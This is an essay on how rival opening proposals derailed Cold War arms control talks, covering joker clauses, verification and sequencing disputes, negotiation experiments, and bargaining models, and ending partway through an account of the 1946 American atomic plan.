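# How rival opening proposals have derailed arms control talks, and how US-China talks on AI could avoid it

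## What an opening proposal does in arms control talks

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, with punishments for violators that no great power could veto. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. Over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither government showed any sign of changing its position.

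In arms control talks, governments negotiate limits on their weapons, such as how many and what kinds each may keep and whether it may test them. Diplomats of the 1940s and 1950s mostly said "disarmament", which strictly means cutting or abolishing weapons, while arms control also covers limits that leave large forces in place. Talks usually start from an opening proposal, the first full set of terms that a side puts forward, in public or in private. Rival proposals are opening proposals that two sides draft separately on the same subject, as Washington and Moscow did in 1946.

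Rival proposals were routine in the early Cold War. In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, Joseph Nogee (1960) reviewed almost fifteen years of near-constant negotiation and found that every disarmament effort up to then had failed. He thought the failures were fairly easy to explain, since governments depend on arms for their security and give them up reluctantly, but he was puzzled that the two sides kept negotiating.

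### What a government can want from a proposal

Governments make proposals for several reasons at once, and agreement is only one of them. Fred Iklé, a sociologist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Plunkett Lake Press, *Fred Charles Iklé*), made this point in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). He defined negotiation as a process in which parties put forward explicit proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement", a definition that Jeong's *International Negotiation* calls classic. The word "ostensibly" matters because it means the parties have to present their proposals as a route to agreement but don't have to want one.

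*Negotiation in International Relations* (García Iragorri, 2003) summarises Iklé's account of why governments negotiate. They may want to prolong an existing arrangement, end fighting or restore relations, shift something in their own favour at the other side's expense, or create new obligations. They may also want what Iklé called side effects, which are results that do not depend on an agreement: keeping in contact, putting off violence, learning about the opponent, deceiving the opponent, spreading propaganda, and influencing third parties. Most governments have several of these objectives at once, and the two sides may have quite different combinations.

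In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France put a joint disarmament proposal to the UN General Assembly. Two months later the staff of the Psychological Strategy Board, a Washington body concerned with propaganda and opinion abroad, assessed how well the proposal was working. Their secret, unusually frank study is attached to the CIA's *Memorandum for General Smith from FNJ* (1952). The staff counted it a success that the UN had created a Disarmament Commission with terms of reference close to the Western draft, because the Soviets now felt obliged to take part despite their objections. They found that the proposal had reassured European allies that the United States wanted peace, and they noted relief in the European press that the West had at last put the Soviets in the position of having to say "no". The staff had also hoped to ease Soviet fears, but this had plainly failed,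 and Moscow seemed to read the proposal as psychological warfare.

The same study warned that audiences might dismiss the proposal as propaganda, and some did. It also warned that if the public came to expect real disarmament soon, Washington would face a commitment it could not meet without endangering its own security. The board's job was to measure psychological effects, so its staff judged an offer to Moscow largely by its reception in Paris and Delhi. But they did treat disarmament as a real aim for some later year when tensions had eased, and this evidence does not show that the three governments wanted only public approval.

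Gaining time is the side effect that outsiders find hardest to see, because a stalling government behaves much like a careful one. *Words of War*, a book about negotiation in wartime, gives an example from the 1970s. Several NATO countries wanted to shrink their conventional forces, and the United States feared that it would have to fill the gap, so it suggested that the alliance negotiate joint reductions with the Soviet bloc. Both superpowers encouraged the talks while intending them to make little progress, and NATO members largely kept up their military spending in the meantime. The Harvard Crimson's *Disarmament Prospects* gives a similar account from Harold Stassen, who had represented the United States in the disarmament talks of the 1950s. He said each side in that decade would propose a complicated plan that it knew the other would refuse, and so gain time to develop weapons.

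### The joker clause

Nogee wrote that every plan from either side combined terms of wide popular appeal with at least one term that the other side could not possibly accept. He called the unacceptable term the "joker". The side proposing the plan knew that its rival would have to refuse, and could then present the rival as an enemy of disarmament in general. *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), by Nogee and John Spanier, is about this kind of gamesmanship.

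In an invented example, Northland and Southland are rivals with about a thousand long-range missiles each. Northland publishes a plan under which both countries would scrap half their missiles within three years, watched by neutral observers. Article 7 adds that each country must close its military bases abroad before the first missile is scrapped. The wording treats both countries the same, but only Southland has bases abroad. It has twenty, and three allies depend on them for their defence.

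Southland now has no good reply. If it accepts, it loses its allies. If it refuses, Northland's spokesmen truthfully announce that Southland has turned down a plan to halve the missiles. If it accepts everything except Article 7, Northland answers that the plan is a package, and people who have read only the headlines see Southland quibbling over details. A year later Northland can drop Article 7 with a show of generosity and replace it with another term that Southland can't accept. Nogee used this kind of substitution to explain why, in real talks, the two sides kept appearing to narrow their differences without ever getting closer to a treaty.

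A joker clause can be as simple as an equal percentage cut. In 1948 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called on the great powers to cut their troops by one third. The proposal sounded fair, but the Soviet army was by far the largest, and Nogee points out that equal percentage cuts would have left the Western powers permanently inferior.

To tell a joker clause from a sincere demand, outsiders can ask whether the rest of the plan would work without the clause, and whether the plan's author had already heard the other side reject the same term. They can also watch what the author does when the other side concedes everything else. Someone who sincerely wants the agreement will either trade the clause away or explain what he needs in its place. The most revealing question is whether the author would sign if the other side accepted the plan. Nogee doubted that the US Congress would have gone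 along with Baruch's plan if the Soviets had accepted it.

These questions are hard to answer, as the Western reply on nuclear testing in 1957 shows. In June of that year the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to allow control posts on its territory to police a test ban. The Western powers then made a ban conditional on a supervised halt to the production of fissionable material, the fuel for bombs. Nogee calls this condition the joker in the American response, a term meant to be refused, since Moscow was known to oppose supervision of its atomic industry. But the demand may have been sincere. President Eisenhower had proposed such a halt on its own the year before, and his ambassador had linked it to a test ban on the grounds that without it, both sides would go on stockpiling bombs even if they stopped testing them. Washington formally dropped the condition early in 1959, which could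 mean either that the joker was no longer useful or that a sincere demand had become too hard to maintain.

The trouble is partly in the definition, because a government may know that the other side will refuse a term and still need it. Nogee allowed that some jokers were bargaining points, meant to be traded away for concessions, and that others came from disputes inside the proposing government. A defence ministry that dislikes a treaty can insist on an impossible clause, while the foreign minister who presents the plan may sincerely hope the other side accepts it. It is therefore hard to tell from the text alone why a term was included, and the people who know seldom say. According to a Cold War paper that the Nautilus Institute (2012) later put online, both powers made public proposals that each knew the other would find unacceptable, and then accused each other of intransigence. The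 paper conceded that nobody in the West knew for certain whether Soviet leaders were willing to accommodate Western concerns.

Failure does not prove bad faith either. *Words of War* calls a negotiation insincere when a party uses it mainly for side effects, and bases that label on intentions, not results. Intentions can also change from one round to the next. Nogee judged that the pattern of jokers was clearer in Soviet plans than in Western ones. He was an American writing in 1960, mostly from speeches and published texts, so that judgement deserves more caution than his description of the device.

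### Agenda control, verification and the order of steps

Even a plan without a joker clause can give its author an advantage through agenda control, which is the power to decide which subjects the parties discuss, in what order, and from whose draft. A government that gets the others to work through its text has already chosen the subjects. This is why delegations sometimes quarrel over the agenda itself. Time reported that American and Soviet delegates at one round in Geneva spent six weeks without agreeing on what to discuss. The Soviet delegate wanted to limit the opening agenda to his government's proposal that all nations cut their defence budgets by 10 to 15 per cent. The Americans would debate it only alongside proposals of their own, including a freeze on the production of nuclear missiles and warheads.

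Governments fought over the forum for the same reason. In December 1945 the Soviets accepted the American idea of a UN atomic commission but insisted that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States. The Department of Energy's history describes this as more than a procedural difference, which seems right. Governments also fought over membership. When the General Assembly enlarged its Disarmament Commission to twenty-five countries in 1957, sixteen of them were American allies, and the Soviet Union refused to attend. Two years later the powers agreed on a committee of ten, with five members from each bloc.

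The most stubborn dispute was over verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Diplomats of the time called it "control". Verification is difficult because inspectors see more than the treaty requires. American officials feared that without inspection the Soviet Union would cheat while the democracies relaxed, and Soviet officials feared that inspection would amount to espionage, run by boards on which their opponents always had the majority.

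In 1958 the West and the Soviet Union met to discuss ways of preventing a surprise attack, and their proposals were far apart. Western experts suggested, among other things, stationing observers at almost every major airfield that long-range aircraft used. The Soviet counter-offer allowed at most six ground posts in the entire Soviet Union, each with no more than four control officers, half of them Soviet citizens. Nogee calculated that this left twelve foreigners to monitor all land forces in the largest country in the world.

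This led to the sequence dispute, a recurring quarrel over whether control or disarmament comes first. The order matters because whoever moves first carries the risk. A country that scraps its weapons before inspectors arrive cannot know whether its rival has done the same. If it instead lets inspectors in before anyone disarms, it shows its rival where its forces are and gets nothing in return if the talks collapse. Western governments generally wanted control in place from the start. Gromyko's plan of 1946 put it after the ban, and in 1959 the Soviet government was still complaining that demands for "control before disarmament" blocked every approach to the problem. A French formula of the 1950s tried to resolve the dispute by having the two advance together, with as much disarmament at each stage as inspectors could then check. Both sides could accept this in principle, but nobody managed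 to turn it into a schedule.

Nogee observed that governments demand control because they do not trust each other, yet they need considerable trust before they will let each other's inspectors in. A demand about which step comes first can therefore have the effect of a joker clause even when the government making it is sincere.

### Two explanations for failed talks

One reading of this history is that rival public proposals sink talks. A government that publishes its plan commits itself to a position that its leaders would suffer politically for abandoning. The other government publishes its own plan instead of amending the first. After that, every concession looks like a retreat, each side cites the other's refusals in its speeches, and the distrust that made agreement hard at the beginning gets worse. Nogee offers some support for this reading. He thought the public record and the many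 onlookers at the United Nations had hampered both sides, and he observed that the more fruitful groups tended to be small ones, often outside the UN.

On the other reading, talks fail because the parties' interests conflict, and the proposals only reflect that conflict. This was closer to Nogee's own view, since he thought arms races were more a result of international tension than a cause of it. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* notes that Russian and Soviet leaders, who usually lagged in military technology, often called for bans on weapons they did not yet have, while American diplomats, who often led, called for freezing the existing balance. Each government asked for what suited it, and would presumably have asked for the same things in private. Better understanding would not necessarily have helped either. Ford and Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, remark that parties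 sometimes fight precisely because they understand each other's interests.

An opening proposal can affect whether talks produce a treaty only if there is a zone of agreement, a set of terms that both sides would prefer to having no agreement. When one exists, a bad opening can keep the parties from finding it. The best evidence of this would come from the same governments, with the same interests, negotiating once through published plans and once without them, but such cases are rare. From 1954 to 1957 five powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, discussed disarmament in private and still reached a stalemate, which counts against blaming publicity alone. But in the summer of 1958 experts from both blocs needed less than eight weeks to agree on how to detect nuclear tests. They had a narrow technical question and no power to commit their governments, and nuclear testing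 was the one subject on which both sides by then had some reason to want a result.

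## What negotiation research says about proposing first

Negotiation research can help show how a bad opening proposal could keep two governments from reaching a treaty even when there are terms both would accept, and when it probably wouldn't. Psychologists have studied part of this problem since the 1980s by testing how people judge and answer offers. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of the incentives. The experiments mostly involve people with little at stake, and the models leave out most of what diplomats do, so neither is enough to explain why a particular conference failed.

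### Offers from an adversary

In the 1980s the psychologist Constance Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Everyone heard the same plan, but the researchers credited it to different sources. When they credited it to President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it was even-handed or favourable to the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when they credited it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they credited it to Mikhail Gorbachev.

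Stillinger and Lee Ross named this tendency to rate an offer as worse because an adversary made it "reactive devaluation". Ross described it in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), a chapter in a book on barriers to settling conflicts. In the pedestrian survey, suspicion of the Soviet leader accounted for most of the difference in ratings. Compared with attribution to anonymous analysts, Reagan's name raised the favourable share by only 10 points, while Gorbachev's lowered it by 36.

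The respondents may not have been making a mistake. A pedestrian can't work out which arsenal a given cut would hurt more, but he can be fairly sure that Gorbachev would not propose a plan that harmed the Soviet Union. If he also assumes a fixed pie, where one side's gain is the other's loss, then Soviet support for the plan is evidence against it. Psychologists who study the effect accept that this inference can be reasonable when people are unsure what a proposal is worth. Governments that put joker clauses into attractive plans give people another reason to make it. The fixed-pie assumption is the weak part of this reasoning, since both countries could gain from a lower risk of war, and Moscow might like a plan for that reason alone.

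Psychologists have proposed other causes. One is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh what we would give up more heavily than what we would receive, which makes an even trade look like a bad one. Another is naive realism, the belief that we see a dispute as it really is, so anyone who sees it differently must be biased. Someone who thinks this way will assume the other side's plan is slanted before reading it.

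People who live with a conflict show the same tendency. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies in Israel. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan by their own government less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. This is better evidence of bias than the American survey, because any Palestinian trick that readers found in the plan was imaginary.

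For the next study, Maoz and colleagues used a Palestinian plan and included Israeli Arabs as well as Israeli Jews. Both groups thought less of the plan when they believed the other side had written it. The researchers also showed people a proposal attributed to the Israeli government, which was dovish (inclined to compromise) at the time. Arab respondents and Jewish hawks, who opposed compromise, saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks seem to have distrusted the offer because they saw their own government as an opponent. A leader who proposes an arms treaty may therefore face reactive devaluation at home before the foreign government has answered.

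The last of the three studies looked at how readers interpret a proposal's terms. To take an invented example, people might find a promise to withdraw troops "in stages" prudent when their own government makes it and evasive when the enemy does. If readers interpret vague terms according to who wrote them, precise terms should leave less room for suspicion, although they also give each side more to object to.

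The other side's reaction to an offer can matter as much as who proposed it. In another experiment, Israeli Jews read a press report about a concession Israel had proposed, and their opinion of it depended on whether they read that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. But experimenters also found that disputants could overcome the fixed-pie belief once they understood that an agreement favouring one side would not work in practice. That argument should suit arms control, because a government that feels cheated by a treaty can usually leave it or quietly break it.

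The people in these experiments rated proposals, which is very different from deciding whether to sign one. Delegates have weeks to study a text and experts to calculate its effects, so they depend less on the author's name than a pedestrian does. Voters and many legislators are more like the pedestrian in this respect. Reactive devaluation should therefore do more harm when a government publishes its plan than when it shares it privately, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments compared the two.

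### First offers and prices

In ordinary haggling, the side that goes first usually does better. In three experiments reported in *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001), a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split a fixed gain. In all three, whichever side made the first offer got the better outcome, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The explanation is anchoring, in which a first number or first draft pulls the final result toward it. People judging an uncertain value tend to start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. A high asking price also makes a buyer think of reasons the thing might be worth that much.

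Preparation weakens the effect. Galinsky and Mussweiler found that the first mover lost the advantage when the person receiving the offer concentrated on information that contradicted it, such as his own target. Other researchers have since confirmed the first-mover advantage in several cultures and for both powerful and weak negotiators. Galinsky told Columbia Business School that weak negotiators could make up for their lack of power by making the first offer. But he warned that going first works best for someone who knows the item's market value and what it is worth to each side.

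When the two sides know different things, going first can be a mistake for both. In an online experiment, 130 Americans imagined the sale of a small duck sculpture. Those playing the seller had inherited it and had no idea of its value, while those playing the antique dealer knew it was worth $350,000 to $500,000. When everyone was told to name an opening price, the sellers asked for $324 on average, and the dealers offered about $236,600. Either side would have done far better by letting the other speak first.

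Nobody in that experiment bargained, and the gap in knowledge was extremely wide. The same researchers then tried a more ordinary case, in which 86 international students in Israel bargained in pairs over what a business traveller in Namibia should pay a taxi driver to wait two hours. Only the driver knew that the going rate was about $1.50 an hour. The pairs settled at an average of $49.50 when the traveller made the first offer and $11.36 when the driver did. Travellers who went first guessed far too high, while drivers who went first stayed close to the normal fare and missed the chance of a much larger one.

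A government often knows its own weapons and fears well but the other side's badly, so its opening proposal can offer more than the other side would have demanded. Experiments on bargaining over several issues at once have found that a first offer can also backfire when it reveals where the two sides already want the same thing. The other side can then demand a concession in return for a term it wanted anyway.

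Very extreme first offers can also end in no deal. In one experiment, people who had faced an aggressive first offer were less satisfied and less willing to deal with the same person again. When participants could bargain with many partners in a market, those who made aggressive first offers closed fewer deals and earned less overall. Two nuclear powers can't switch to other partners and have to keep dealing with each other, so for them the loss of goodwill may be the more serious problem.

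These results apply only partly to talks between states. A price is a single number, whereas an arms treaty has dozens of terms and no common unit for comparing, say, a missile with an inspector. Unlike a haggler in a laboratory, a delegate answers to a foreign ministry, a defence ministry, and perhaps a legislature and several allies, any of which can reject what he has agreed. And when two governments publish rival proposals, the talks begin with two anchors instead of one.

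The most serious limit of the taxi experiment is that it tested who would gain from a deal, and all 43 pairs reached one. In arms control, the more pressing question is whether the parties reach a deal at all. Anchoring is a plausible reason why governments want to publish first, and it may affect the numbers in a treaty they eventually sign, but the experiment is poor evidence on why they so often fail to agree.

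### The power of the person who writes the text

Writing the first draft can also give its author an advantage that has nothing to do with psychology. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The official wants the largest budget possible and knows what the voters want.

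Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 50, and he dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50 in either direction. If the fallback is 40, he will accept anything up to 60, because 60 is no further from 50 than 40 is. If the fallback is zero, which would close the schools, he will accept anything up to 100, so the official can get his vote for a budget twice as large as he wants. Romer and Rosenthal proved that, for a whole electorate, as long as the fallback is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget the official can get passed and may raise it.

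A later change in Oregon law provided a test. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed budget, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed districts at least as many dollars as they had spent the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

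The same arithmetic applies to a bargain between two states. Suppose an agreement creates 10 units of benefit to divide, and the state receiving the offer would get 2 without a deal. If the proposing state writes the only text and can refuse all changes, it needs to offer only slightly more than 2 and can keep almost 8. The better the receiving state would do without a deal, the less the proposing state can keep. If the receiving state would get 4, for example, the proposing state can keep only about 6.

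But this power depends on a monopoly over proposals. Romer and Rosenthal stress that voters in the referendum can't hold out for the budget they would like best because nobody else can put a competing budget to them, whereas a sovereign government can always write its own text. Rival proposals are therefore partly a defence against agenda control, and a government that could accept much of the other side's plan still has a reason to answer with a complete plan instead of a list of amendments. An observer who sees only the two conflicting texts could easily mistake this for a refusal to negotiate.

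### Holding out for the better deal

When two plans have been proposed, each government can hope that the other will give in first. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models this standoff. Two states must choose between two possible agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each has a favourite. Their yearly benefits add up to 1, so an agreement that gives one state 0.7 gives the other 0.3. Each year without an agreement harms both states. The standoff ends when one state gives in and accepts the agreement it likes less.

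Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The model allows only two agreements, so the states can't settle on 0.5 each instead of 0.7 and 0.3. Fearon acknowledges that states could usually divide an issue in many more ways, but he points out that a government may find a new offer very hard to produce, because its ministries and interest groups have to agree on it first. He also thought that American and Soviet arms control bargaining had often looked like two sides holding out for a concession.

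After the states agree, they still have to keep the agreement, and in the model each can gain for a while by cheating. If the other state catches it, both stop cooperating for good. A state will keep its word when the following condition holds:

r × D ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here z is the state's yearly benefit from the agreement, a is its yearly benefit while cheating undetected, and c is the yearly loss from having no cooperation. D is the time the other state needs to detect the cheating and respond. The discount rate r is how heavily the state discounts the future, so r = 0.10 means a benefit next year counts for about a tenth less than the same benefit now, and ln is the natural logarithm.

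With invented values of a = 1.5, c = 0.2 and r = 0.10, a state that receives 0.5 will stay honest if the other state can catch cheating within about 5.3 years. A state that receives only 0.3 has less to lose, so the other must be able to catch cheating within about 3.5 years. Lopsided agreements therefore need faster verification than equal ones.

The model also gives the average wait. If the better agreement is worth x to a state and the worse one y, and if the states do not settle at once, the expected time until one of them gives in is:

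T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement. Take x = 0.7, y = 0.3, costs of 0.2 each and r = 0.10, with time in years. The expected wait is four years. If the two plans were closer together, at 0.6 and 0.4, it would fall to about 20 months. It would also fall, to two and a half years, if the cost of having no agreement rose to 0.5 for each state.

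If both governments care more about the future, so that r drops from 0.10 to 0.05, the state receiving 0.3 will stay honest even if detection takes about seven years. This makes the agreement easier to enforce, but the expected wait for it doubles from four years to eight. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon's main result is that a long future does help states keep agreements, but also delays them, because it makes the terms more valuable and so gives each state more reason to hold out for its own.

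In this model, two states can lose years to bargaining even though they know each other's interests, a zone of agreement exists, and neither misreads an offer or feels insulted by one. This delay doesn't fit either of the two usual explanations for failed arms talks very well, because the states are in conflict over terms but would both gain from agreeing. The delay doesn't depend on publishing proposals, although published plans that are far apart could prolong it if they become the only two options that either bureaucracy will consider.

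The model has weak points. It allows for immediate agreement as well as long delay, and the formula describes only cases with some chance of delay. It also assumes that both agreements would last. Fearon notes that governments have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect no agreement to be enforceable, because they can hold out forever, or concede everything and then ignore what they signed. A government then loses nothing by using its proposals for propaganda, so a run of unserious plans may be a sign that nobody has solved the verification problem.

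### Public commitments

A government can try to win this kind of contest by making it painful for itself to give in. If a president tells voters that he will never accept fewer than 500 missiles, the other side may believe that he can't sign for 400. This is a public commitment, an announced position that a leader would suffer politically for abandoning. Political scientists call that political damage an audience cost, since a domestic audience imposes it. An opening proposal carries no audience cost, and so is not a public commitment, if the government makes it privately or if voters would be happy to see it dropped.

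Much of the work on audience costs treats them as a way to convey information. A determined leader makes a public threat that a bluffer would be afraid to make, which shows the other side that he is serious. Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, removed that function from their model by giving both sides complete information. Leaders could still use public commitments to force better terms out of each other. When both did so, war became an equilibrium outcome, meaning that neither leader could do better by changing course alone.

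Two such commitments can destroy a deal, as a small example shows. Northland and Southland, the invented rivals with the missile plan, are negotiating again. Plan A is worth 7 to Northland and 3 to Southland. Plan B is worth 3 to Northland and 7 to Southland. A compromise is worth 5 to each, and no deal is worth 2 to each. Before the talks, each leader decides whether to pledge publicly to accept nothing less than his own plan. A leader who pledges and then signs for less loses 4.

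If neither leader pledges, they sign the compromise and get 5 each. If only Northland's leader pledges, he will refuse the compromise, because it would leave him with 5 minus 4, or 1, and he gets 2 without a deal. Southland's leader can see this, so he accepts Plan A, which gives him 3, rather than get 2 from no deal. If both leaders pledge, each will accept only his own plan, and the talks fail.

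| | Southland does not pledge | Southland pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland does not pledge** | Northland 5, Southland 5 | Northland 3, Southland 7 |
| **Northland pledges** | Northland 7, Southland 3 | Northland 2, Southland 2 |

This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each leader would like to pledge if the other stays quiet, and to stay quiet if the other pledges. If one leader pledges first and everybody hears it, the other's best reply is silence, since 3 is better than 2. Leaders therefore have a reason to publish early. An early pledge wrecks the talks only if the other leader pledges too, either because he has already prepared his pledge or because his rivals at home would punish him for keeping quiet.

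When neither leader can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each pledges with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between pledging and staying quiet. A leader who pledges gets 7 if the other stays quiet and 2 if the other pledges, for an average of 7(1 − p) + 2p, or 7 − 5p. A leader who stays quiet gets 5 if the other does too and 3 if the other pledges, for an average of 5(1 − p) + 3p, or 5 − 2p. The two averages are equal when p is 2/3.

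Each leader therefore pledges two-thirds of the time. Both pledge 4/9 of the time (2/3 × 2/3), and the talks then fail, even though a compromise worth 5 to each side was available and neither leader made a mistake. Each gets 3⅔ on average, compared with 5 if pledges were impossible.

Once the penalty is above 3, the level needed here to make a pledge binding, its size hardly matters. How bad it would be to have no deal matters more. If no deal were worth 2.5 instead of 2, each leader would pledge four times in five and the talks would fail 64 per cent of the time. If it were worth nothing, and the penalty were high enough for pledges to bind, the talks would fail only 16 per cent of the time. Leaders who are more afraid of failure take fewer risks with public pledges. By the same logic, a government that would be comfortable without a treaty has less to lose by publishing an uncompromising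 plan, and its decision to do so may have little to do with its opponent's interests.

Leventoğlu and Tarar found a different structure, a prisoner's dilemma, in a 2005 model of public commitments made before negotiations. When breaking a commitment would hurt the two negotiators about equally, each did better by making a high public demand whatever the other did, but both would have been better off if neither could make one. Leventoğlu and Tarar saw this as a reason to negotiate in secret.

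The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if breaking a pledge lowers a leader's payoff by only 1.5 and a single pledge is still enough to win 7 to 3. If both leaders pledge, the compromise is now worth accepting, and each gets 3.5 after the penalty. A leader therefore gets 7 by pledging instead of 5 by staying quiet when the other stays quiet, and 3.5 instead of 3 when the other pledges. Both leaders always pledge, and each ends up with 3.5 instead of the 5 they would get if neither pledged.

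In a game of chicken, a leader who is sure that his rival will pledge has a reason to keep quiet, so a clear warning or a prompt private message might save the deal. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same message changes nothing, because each leader does better by pledging whatever the other does. The leaders then need an arrangement that stops both of them from pledging. It is hard to know in advance which game two governments are playing, since that depends on what each would lose at home.

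It also depends on whether voters punish leaders who back down. Survey experiments have found evidence that they can, but the punishment is not automatic. *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining* (Park 2019) questions the usual assumption that citizens always punish a broken commitment, and models when they would. A voter who thinks the final treaty is good may not care much that the president once promised a better one.

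*The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the related belief that leaders who compromise lose the respect of their own public, and tests ways to avoid that loss. It considers proposal power, meaning control over the terms on offer. If leaders can present a compromise as their own proposal instead of a surrender to somebody else's, publishing an opening plan need not stop them from compromising later. But a leader who calls the other side's plan a threat to national survival will find it harder to present half of that plan as his own idea a year later.

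### What publicity is good for

So far secrecy looks like the safer choice, but it also has drawbacks. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) uses a game-theoretic model to compare bargaining in public with bargaining in private. Openness helps citizens hold officials to account, but it may also harm the bargaining, an effect scholars had studied less. Stasavage found support for the model's predictions in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should debate in public, and in the more recent dispute over opening the meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers.

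Letting voters watch a delegate negotiate has two effects that are hard to separate. Voters don't know whether he will defend their interests or trade them away for an easy success, and being watched gives him a reason to defend them. It also gives him a reason to look tough even when a concession would serve voters better, because they can't easily tell a sensible concession from a betrayal. In private, he can make sensible concessions but also bad ones. How much of the talks the public should want to see therefore depends on how much it trusts its negotiators.

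Openness also has practical benefits in arms control. A treaty negotiated in secret may still need a legislature's approval, and members who learn its terms only at the end have had no chance to object while the text could still change. They may also wonder what else the negotiators agreed to. Publicity can help with the foreign government too. If the theory of audience costs is right, the other side learns more from a public statement that would be damaging to retract than from a private assurance that could be dropped without consequence, and this can prevent a conflict caused by one side misjudging how determined the other is.

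States excluded from a negotiation have the strongest reason to want it to be open. Governments that bring a trade dispute to the World Trade Organization begin with private consultations, which the rules provide to make a settlement easier. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, an analysis of trade flows in individual products, accepts that states are more likely to settle behind closed doors, but argues that privacy also lets the two parties strike deals at the expense of other countries. Two nuclear powers could similarly agree to remove missiles from one region while leaving themselves free to move them to another, and governments there would hear about it only after the signing.

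## The American and Soviet atomic plans of 1946

The first talks on nuclear weapons took place mostly in public. The United States and the Soviet Union presented their plans to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in front of ten other governments, and the Department of Energy notes that records of private exchanges between the two are rare. The General Assembly had set up the commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council plus Canada. It was asked to propose ways to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and keep atomic energy peaceful.

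The founding resolution called for the commission to work in separate stages, each giving governments the confidence to begin the next. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the Americans got this wording mainly by agreeing that the commission would answer to the Security Council, as the Soviets wanted. Both parts of this bargain later led to disputes. The two governments disagreed about what should happen at which stage, and about whether the Security Council veto should protect a country that broke the rules.

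### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee took technical advice from a board under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Much of the board's thinking came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The two groups published their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March.

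The board did not think that inspection alone could work. Making fuel for a power station takes most of the same steps as making fuel for a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The board therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every facility that could readily be used for a weapons programme. Governments would run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. A government running its own uranium separation plant would then be in violation whatever the plant was for, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions.

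This arrangement was also meant to give warning of an attack. One of the drafters imagined the ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to seize an atomic plant from the Authority's staff. The ruler would still need about a year to make a bomb, during which other countries could go to war with him using conventional weapons. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its own soil.

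The scheme depended partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant contaminating it so that it would still run a reactor but could not easily be used in a bomb. The board believed chemists could do this, but the idea failed. The report included no provisions for punishing violators. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would rely on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

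The board's first draft had no timetable for the transfer, but Acheson's committee insisted on one. Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science adviser, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out in detail to show Americans where they would stand if someone double-crossed them. The consultants thought this was bad tactics. They feared it would imply distrust and give the plan a "made-in-America stamp" that would prejudice other countries against it. Psychologists later called a similar effect reactive devaluation. The consultants wrote the section anyway, because somebody else would have if they had refused.

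Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation, describes the order of the transfer in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986). The United States would hand over its technical knowledge first, then its plants, then its nuclear material, and last its weapons laboratories and finished bombs, of which it had about half a dozen in mid-1946. The Authority's first task, however, would be a worldwide survey of uranium. Foreign staff would therefore be working inside the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up any bombs, and the whole process could take years.

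### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal report because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He still kept most of its proposals, but replaced international ownership of mines with a looser "dominion" over them after mining companies complained. He also told the commission that the public had overestimated denaturing.

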